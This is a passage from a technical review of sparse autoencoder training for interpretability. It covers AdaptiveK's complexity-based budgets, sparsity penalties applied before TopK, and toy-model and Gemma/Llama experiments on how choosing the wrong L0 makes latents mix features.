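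The extra loss term, which plain TopK lacks, can also distort magnitudes. In the example with a cosine of 0.2, the correct magnitudes would have to rise by 8 per cent to match the activation's length, and with a cosine of −0.2 they would have to fall by 9 per cent. The reconstruction loss penalises both changes, so training settles on magnitudes in between.

Near-orthogonality is a common assumption, but top-AFA relies on it more explicitly than most designs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* tested several sparse autoencoders on handwritten digits and concluded that one-pass encoders implicitly depend on near-orthogonality, which limits their ability to extract correlated features. *OrtSAE* adds a penalty on high cosine similarity between latents. The penalty should make the length identity more accurate for the dictionary, but it could also push latents away from the model's own features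 if those features overlap.

### AdaptiveK: a budget from text complexity

AdaptiveK is based on the idea that complex text needs more latents, and it measures complexity using another language model. It does not rely on the length identity.

GPT-4.1-mini scores each 1,024-token passage from 0 to 10 on six criteria. Conceptual density counts for 25 per cent of the total, vocabulary and syntax for 20 per cent each, specialised knowledge for 15 per cent, and logical structure and dependence on outside context for 10 per cent each. A linear probe learns to predict the total from the activation of the passage's last token. On Pythia-70M, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.72, and two nonlinear predictors did about equally well. Correlations were generally higher in larger models.

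For a predicted score c, the budget with the default settings is

k = 20 + 300 / (1 + exp(−0.6(c − 5))).

This is an S-shaped curve that gives k = 170 at the middle score of 5. *AdaptiveK* includes these examples:

| Score from GPT-4.1-mini | Probe's prediction | k |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.18 | 95 |
| 5.2 | 5.39 | 187 |
| 9.6 | 8.91 | 294 |

The first passage would have received a budget of 48 if the probe had predicted its score correctly. Like most imperfect predictors, the probe predicts scores too close to the average for extreme cases, so simple passages get more latents than their true scores would give them. On Gemma 2 2B, budgets in the test set ranged from 96 to 291, although the formula allows 20 to 320.

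The probe trains first, then the autoencoder trains with the probe frozen, and both train together for the last tenth of training. A penalty keeps the probe close to its original weights so that the reconstruction loss does not simply train it to allow more latents.

The score describes a whole passage, whereas TopK's problem concerns single tokens. The target score would be the same whether the passage ended in a comma or a technical term. The score also measures how demanding the text is for a reader, which may differ from how many features the model represents. On Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction quality was similar at six positions between the 10th and the 1,000th token. This shows that the method runs on shorter contexts, but not that it gives a simple token a smaller budget than a dense one in the same passage.

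### Does the varying budget explain AdaptiveK's results?

The main experiments covered eight language models: two Pythia models, two Gemma 2 models, Llama 3.1 8B, two Qwen3 models and Phi-4. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents. At similar L0, AdaptiveK had lower reconstruction error than seven alternatives, including TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. It also did well on tests of whether latents separate concepts, though Matryoshka was slightly ahead on sparse probing.

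All the autoencoders in the reconstruction comparison trained on 250,000 activations, one per passage, which is about 122 training steps with batches of 2,048. The results therefore show which design learns fastest from very little data, and the ranking could change with the hundreds of millions of tokens that researchers normally use.

A test of the formula's steepness on Gemma 2 2B gives a better idea of how much the varying budget contributes, because a steeper curve spreads the budgets further apart.

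| Steepness | Range of k | Average k | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 73.8% |
| 6 (default) | 96–291 | 214 | 74.3% |
| 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 74.2% |

Going from the narrowest budget range to the widest raised explained variance by only 0.4 points, even though the average budget rose by 44 latents. In another test, raising the maximum budget from 320 to 480 increased the average budget from 214 to 313 and explained variance by 2.5 points. At that rate, 44 more latents alone should add about 1.1 points. Widening the range therefore seems not to have helped on this model, and much of AdaptiveK's lead over TopK may come from other differences in training. This could be tested directly by randomly shuffling the same budgets among the passages and checking whether reconstruction gets worse.

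AdaptiveK's loss also contains an L1 penalty, 0.005 × ‖z‖₁/‖x‖, which could bring shrinkage back. For an isolated latent, the penalty lowers the loss-minimizing magnitude by 0.0025 divided by the activation's length, which is negligible unless the activation is extremely short. Consistent with this, γ, the measure of overall shrinkage from the first section, was 0.9995 on Gemma 2 2B.

Later methods learn the budget without complexity scores. Stępień and colleagues use a small network that predicts k from the activation, with a penalty when the average k exceeds a target. Training at first multiplies each latent's value by a weight between 0 and 1, instead of keeping or dropping it outright, so that gradients can reach this network. They found that the autoencoder could still pass information through latents with tiny weights, so they finish training with the network frozen and an ordinary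 TopK step.

*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) replaces the budget with sparsemax, which also lets the number of active latents depend on the input. Standard sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the outputs sum to one. Because these outputs are relative shares, recovering the strengths of features would require a separate estimate of scale.

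### Adding sparsity penalties before TopK

*Beyond the Hard Budget* keeps k fixed and changes the values that TopK ranks. It tests two penalties on autoencoders with 8,192 latents, trained on image representations from CLIP, SigLIP2 and a supervised vision transformer. Let a be the ReLU of the pre-activations on one image.

- The **off-support penalty** is the sum of the values in a that TopK rejects.
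- The **ratio penalty** is ‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂, the sum of all the values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares.

Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects for at least one image in the batch. For any other latent, the reconstruction loss would not counteract the penalty. Without this restriction, the number of dead latents in one CLIP autoencoder rose from 40 to 2,514 under the off-support penalty.

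The off-support penalty applies to a latent's value only on images where TopK rejects it. The penalty could still lower the latent's value on images where TopK selects it, because the same encoder weights produce both values. In the CLIP autoencoder with k = 64, however, the average values of the selected latents barely changed, while the rejected ones fell towards zero. As its weight increased, an L1 penalty on all the values damaged reconstruction much faster than the off-support penalty did.

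The ratio penalty does change the selected magnitudes. Doubling every value leaves the ratio unchanged, so there is no pressure towards uniform shrinkage. But its derivative with respect to a single value a_i is

(1/‖a‖₂)(1 − a_i‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂²),

which is positive when a_i is below ‖a‖₂²/‖a‖₁ and negative when it is above. For the dense token's values of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, the dividing line is 90/20 = 4.5. The penalty pushes 6 and 5 up and the other three down. The CLIP results show the same pattern: the largest magnitude was well above its value without the penalty, and the rest fell away more quickly with rank. Shrinkage therefore returns for the weaker latents, while the strongest ones are inflated. Since the comparison is with ordinary TopK magnitudes, it does not establish which values are closer to the true strengths. A refitting test like OpenAI's would at least show which suit the reconstruction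 better.

TopK still allows up to k active latents, but the ratio penalty concentrates the activation in fewer of them. The square of the ratio roughly counts the effective latents, so four equal values give 4, while values of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.7. When k was lowered after training, only the autoencoders with the ratio penalty lost less accuracy than ordinary TopK. When k was raised, ordinary TopK's error increased, as it had in OpenAI's experiment, but with either penalty the error barely changed. Both penalties leave the latents below the cut-off with values too small to do much harm or to add missing features.

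The off-support penalty may also reduce L0. In the vision transformer with k = 32, the penalty raised the average share of a latent's activating images that came from its main class from 24.4 to 38.4 per cent. If every image activated 32 latents, a latent of average activity could reach at most 26 per cent on the 50,000 validation images, by the same counting as in the BatchTopK section. An average of 38.4 per cent is possible only if activity is spread unevenly across latents or if some images have fewer than 32 positive values. Measuring L0 would distinguish between these two explanations.

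For SigLIP2 on the Open Images dataset with k = 64, the off-support penalty reduced the number of dead latents from 140 to 83, while the ratio penalty increased it from 140 to 254.

Both penalties made the images that activate a latent more similar to one another in nearly every setting, and the off-support penalty usually had the larger effect. The largest gains were in the supervised vision transformer, and the gains in SigLIP2 were small. Reconstruction did not get noticeably worse, partly because the penalty weights were chosen to improve similarity the most without increasing the validation error. The experiments cover only image models, so it is unclear whether the penalties would help on the residual stream of a language model.

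## Gemma and toy models: what a wrong budget does to the latents

The experiments so far mostly tested which latents a budget keeps. But the budget also applies throughout training, so it affects the directions those latents learn. In *Sparse but Wrong* (posted in August 2025 and published at ICML 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value for a given set of activations, and that training at any other value produces latents that mix several features. Their clearest evidence comes from toy models, where they build the activations from known features and can compare every latent with those features.

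### Five features and a budget of 1.8

The smallest toy model has five orthogonal features, each present in 40 per cent of inputs. An input therefore contains two features on average, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

With a BatchTopK budget of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recovered all five features. They then started a second autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with a budget of 1.8, or 1,800 places per 1,000 inputs. Training moved it away from that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each took on part of feature 0's direction, but no part of each other's. With a correlation of −0.4, they took on a negative component of feature 0's direction instead, and with no correlation, the latents did not mix features. The mixing grew as the budget fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents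 barely resembled the features.

Negative mixing could be common in language models because most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

### Why mixing lowers the error

A proof in the paper includes a small numerical example with two orthogonal features, f₁ and f₂, each with strength 1 when present. Feature f₁ occurs alone on 40 per cent of tokens, both features occur on another 40 per cent, and neither occurs on the rest. The budget allows one active latent. The first two rows of the table come from the proof, and the third extends the idea.

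| First latent | Second latent | Error, feature 1 alone | Error, both present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | f₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂ | f₂ | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| f₁ | f₁ + f₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All directions are rescaled to length one. The correct dictionary has the highest error of the three because it loses feature 2 whenever both features are present. The dictionary with the lowest error has a latent for the combination of both features and none for feature 2.

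A short calculation shows why the mixing in the five-feature model had the same sign as the correlation. Let r be the part of feature 0 still missing from the reconstruction after the decoder's offset and feature 0's own latent have contributed. Now add a small amount ε of feature 0's direction to another latent, whose magnitude is z. The missing part becomes r − εz, so the average squared error changes by about

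−2ε × (average of z × r).

Training also adjusts the offset, which brings the average of r to zero, so the average of z × r is the covariance between the latent's magnitude and the missing part of feature 0. A positive ε lowers the error if more of feature 0 than usual is missing when the latent is active, and a negative ε lowers it if less is missing. If the magnitude and the missing part are uncorrelated, mixing doesn't lower the error.

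Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's general proof covers a simpler autoencoder with no offset. It shows that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error if some inputs contain more than k features. Without an offset, r is never negative, so the proof's formula predicts positive mixing between any two features that sometimes occur together. The offset probably explains why the experiments also produced negative mixing, and why unrelated features did not mix.

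They tested BatchTopK and JumpReLU but not TopK, which they expect to behave like BatchTopK. The calculation suggests that TopK could be slightly worse. An active latent takes one of the token's k places, so another feature on the same token is more likely to lose its place. Even unrelated features would then have a small positive covariance.

### Fifty features and a true L0 of 11

The larger toy model has 50 orthogonal features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At L0 = 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary.

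The second figure is about what one would expect from the features' strengths, which average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, according to *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a companion post. On a typical input, the correct dictionary has to omit about six of the eleven features. BatchTopK omits the weakest, each of which adds about 0.8 to the error, for a total of about 4.8. The trained autoencoder's error is 44 per cent lower because its five active latents also carry parts of the other six features.

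Researchers usually compare autoencoder designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. At any L0 below 11, the correct dictionary would look worse than the trained one on such a plot. Even at L0 = 1, where the trained latents had almost no relation to the features, they reconstructed the inputs much better than the correct latents did. BatchTopK's lower error on GPT-2 and Gemma at budgets of 16 to 64 is therefore weaker evidence in its favor. If the true L0 for those models is higher than these budgets, some of the advantage could come from mixing features more effectively.

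When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training with too low a budget and gradually raised it from 2 to the correct value of 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. The autoencoder learned the correct features when they instead lowered the budget from 20 to 11. Makhzani and Frey also lowered the budget during training, to prevent dead units.

### When the budget is too high

When the budget allows more active latents than a token has features, several dictionaries can reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose that latent 1 has the direction f₁ − 0.2f₂ and latent 2 has the direction f₂. A token that contains only feature 1, at strength 5, equals 5 times the first direction plus 1 times the second. The reconstruction is perfect, but latent 2 has a magnitude of 1 although its feature is absent. A budget of one would rule out this solution, but with a budget of two it has the same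 squared error as the correct dictionary.

In the 50-feature model, a budget of 18 left many latents correct, whereas a budget of 5 affected all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that too low a budget may be worse than too high a one. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post about a similar model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5, shows this difference less clearly. A budget of 6 damaged the latents only slightly, but with a budget of 8 most were completely wrong. That budget is about 1.6 times the true L0, as is the budget of 18 in the 50-feature model.

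The post also tries adding the losses for budgets of 4 and 8, a remedy that resembles Multi-TopK. The latents still mixed features when the two losses had equal weight, but the autoencoder recovered all 20 features when the larger budget's loss had 20 times as much weight. OpenAI's Multi-TopK puts most of the weight on the smaller budget, dividing the loss at 4k by eight. Training on two budgets may therefore make more latents usable without preventing them from mixing features.

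### The magnitude of a mixed latent

As an illustration, suppose that a latent for feature 1 has taken on some of feature 0, and its direction is f₁ + 0.2f₀, rescaled to length one. Suppose too that the encoder uses the same direction and has no offset. On a token with feature 0 at strength 10 and no feature 1, the pre-activation is

(0.2 × 10) / √1.04 ≈ 1.96.

The table compares this latent with a correct one, and with one that has taken on a negative amount of feature 0.

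| Feature 1 | Feature 0 | Correct latent | f₁ + 0.2f₀ | f₁ − 0.2f₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 3.92 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6.86 | 2.94 |

In the fourth column, a magnitude of 1.96 can mean either that feature 1 has strength 2 or that it is absent. In the last column, feature 1 is present in the third row but the latent is inactive. A trained encoder can avoid some of these errors by using different weights from the decoder.

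OpenAI's refitting test would not detect this problem, because it keeps the decoder fixed. Suppose feature 0 also has its own correct latent, and feature 0 has strength 10 while feature 1 has strength 5. The refitted magnitudes are about 5.1 for the mixed latent and 9 for feature 0's latent. They reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the magnitude of feature 0's latent is 10 per cent too low because the mixed latent supplies the rest.

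### Searching for the right L0 on Gemma and Llama

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the decoder itself. If many latents take on part of the same feature, their directions become more similar. The measure, c_dec, is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs i < j.

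In the 50-feature model, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the 50 features had to share 40 dimensions and therefore overlapped.

They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents and a range of budgets on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, each on 500 million tokens. On layer 7 of Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that. In both models, the curve bent at an L0 of about 200, just before c_dec rose sharply as L0 decreased. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents identify known concepts, also gave its best results there.

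*Sparse but Wrong* puts the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma at 200 to 250. Most of the public autoencoders it surveyed had an L0 below 100, so it concludes that most are too sparse. The budgets of 50 and 100 in *Qwen-Scope* are also below the Gemma range, but the correct value may differ between models.

The best L0 also depends on the number of latents. With only 25 latents for the 50 toy features, it was about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on average. Even at that L0, the latents mixed in some of the rarer features.

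Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the minimum of some c_dec curves is too broad to identify the best L0, though it can still rule out a very low one. Agreement with probing is also weaker at high L0, and the method requires training a series of autoencoders. A version that adjusts L0 during training worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. They recommend using c_dec alongside other tests, and consider it most useful where no labelled concepts exist, as in models trained on biological data.

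The measure has two further weaknesses. First, it can be low even when the latents don't match features, because random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.017. Second, averaging over all pairs hides mixing within a small group. Two latents that each contain 0.2 of the same feature, as in the illustration, have a cosine of about 0.04. If a tenth of the latents share a feature in this way, only 1 per cent of the pairs are affected, and c_dec rises by less than 0.0004.

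The agreement with sparse probing is useful evidence mainly about the latents' directions. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that this version of probing, with more than 100 tasks, was the most reliable test in a standard benchmark suite. However, probing does not penalise a latent for being active too often, because the classifier can set its own threshold for each latent. On artificial data, directions still matched the features well at high L0, where latents had already begun to activate less accurately. In one set of tasks, with 16 latents per classifier, probing scores had a rank correlation of 0.49 with how well directions matched and −0.22 with how accurately latents activated.

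An L0 that gives good directions may therefore be too high for reliable activity. The GPT-2 paraphrase results also suggest this, since a larger budget added weak activity that rewording easily removed.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* raises a further doubt about probing. On Gemma-2-2b at L0 = 225, a BatchTopK autoencoder with frozen random decoder directions scored 0.70 when the classifier used a single latent, the same as a fully trained one. The test used a smaller set of tasks and does not explain why probing peaked near 200 in the other experiment, but it shows that an autoencoder can get a good probing score without learned directions.

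### One threshold for latents with different scales

A budget can be too high for some latents and too low for others. Take two invented latents:

- **Latent A** has pre-activations between 0.5 and 3 when its feature is present, and at most 0.2 when it is absent.
- **Latent B** has pre-activations between 6 and 20 when its feature is present, and up to 2 when it is absent.

A threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 would work for latent A, and one between 2 and 6 would work for latent B, but BatchTopK applies a single cut-off to both. A cut-off of 1 removes A's weaker activity and sometimes leaves B active when its feature is absent. A larger budget lowers the cut-off, which helps A but makes B worse.

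Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this happens on layer 12 of Gemma. They projected activations onto every decoder direction and plotted the results for different budgets. Mixed latents should produce a wide spread around zero, because they contain pieces of many features. The spread was wide at L0 = 10 and L0 = 2,000, and much narrower at L0 = 200. At L0 = 750 it was narrower still, but a second group of projections appeared at values above 10. They interpret this as a sign that some latents had become purer and others more mixed. The plot pools all latents, so it does not show which ones changed.

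The JumpReLU autoencoders, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK on sparse probing at high L0. For JumpReLU, c_dec also rose much less and was lowest at an L0 of about 250 to 300.

As L0 increased, BatchTopK's global threshold fell, while JumpReLU's average threshold, which started much lower, rose. JumpReLU's thresholds also became more varied. Higher thresholds did not necessarily make latents harder to activate, because the encoder's offsets rose too. For example, if a latent's offset rises by 0.5 and its threshold by 0.2, the latent activates more easily. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the higher thresholds partly compensate for the higher offsets.

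BatchTopK relied more on these offsets, which varied much more between latents than in JumpReLU, possibly because its cut-off receives no gradient and cannot adjust to each latent. Relying on offsets could affect magnitudes. Latent B could lower its offset by 1 to keep its false values of up to 2 below a cut-off of 1, but its genuine magnitudes would then also be 1 too low. Larger encoder weights could correct the average but would leave weak values too low and strong values too high. A ReLU autoencoder faces the same trade-off when it removes false positives. The study did not refit the magnitudes, so it is not known whether BatchTopK latents have this error.

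### Anthropic's JumpReLU training

For these comparisons, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a training method from Anthropic. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Circuits Updates* as a starting point for other groups and say they had not extensively tested each of its choices.

The threshold is hard to train because a small change in it usually leaves the set of active latents, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The original JumpReLU method from Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore uses an artificial gradient for pre-activations close to the threshold. Its sparsity penalty changes only the thresholds, and the other weights train only for reconstruction. Anthropic's version lets the gradient reach all the weights, so the encoder and the thresholds can adjust to each other.

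It also replaces the count of active latents with a smooth penalty. If z is a latent's magnitude multiplied by the length of its decoder direction, the penalty is

λ tanh(4z).

The tanh term is 0.38 at z = 0.1, 0.96 at z = 0.5 and 0.999 at z = 1. Above about z = 1, it adds almost the same amount to the loss for each active latent, so it does little to shrink large magnitudes. With λ = 20, which Conerly and colleagues call a reasonable default, including an isolated latent lowers the loss only if its strength is above √20, or about 4.5, where the tanh curve is practically flat.

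Another small term pushes inactive latents up towards their thresholds, which leaves fewer dead latents. The encoder's initial offsets make about 10,000 latents active on each input, and the sparsity penalty then rises from zero throughout training. L0 therefore starts very high and falls, which is the direction that worked in the experiment with changing budgets.

In the 50-feature model, this method settled close to the true L0 of 11 for a wide range of penalty weights. This is easier in that model because nearly all the feature strengths are close to 1, so omitting a real feature makes reconstruction much worse, while adding an extra latent barely improves it.

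A language model may have features of every strength, with no such gap between useful and useless latents. On Gemma, a weaker penalty did produce JumpReLU autoencoders with an L0 well above 300. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the individual thresholds in these autoencoders may still be near their correct values, which would explain the better probing results, but they could not check this because Gemma's true features are unknown.

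### Later tests of the correct budget

A correct L0 does not guarantee correct latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, BatchTopK missed nearly all the true features even though its budget matched the true L0 and it had as many latents as features. TopK recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered only 43 per cent, and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

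The features in that test were independent, so correlations cannot explain the failures. The data also had 32 features per dimension, compared with 0.5 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, who ran the test, suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. If so, the flexibility that lowers BatchTopK's reconstruction error may also make the wrong features easier to learn.

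Well-matched directions do not guarantee stable magnitudes either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the decoder directions and codes of TopK autoencoders and found that similar directions were not enough to establish similar codes. Bal similarly explains that the well-matched latents mentioned earlier are inactive because other latents usually outrank them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on their later benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, at L0 values from 15 to 45, which include the true L0 of 34. As L0 rose, latents missed their features less often but were more often active when those features were absent. No L0 removed both kinds of error. The best autoencoder design scored about 0.88 on F1, which combines the two kinds of error, while classifiers trained directly on the known features scored 0.97.

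BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly on this benchmark, but this is only weak evidence against separate thresholds, because the features' average strengths ranged only from 4 to 5 and a single threshold can suit them all. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary more from input to input, the latents' directions matched the features' directions better, but their activity became less accurate because weak activity was hard to tell apart from overlap with other features. At the highest variation, L1 autoencoders matched the directions better than any other design, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain why.
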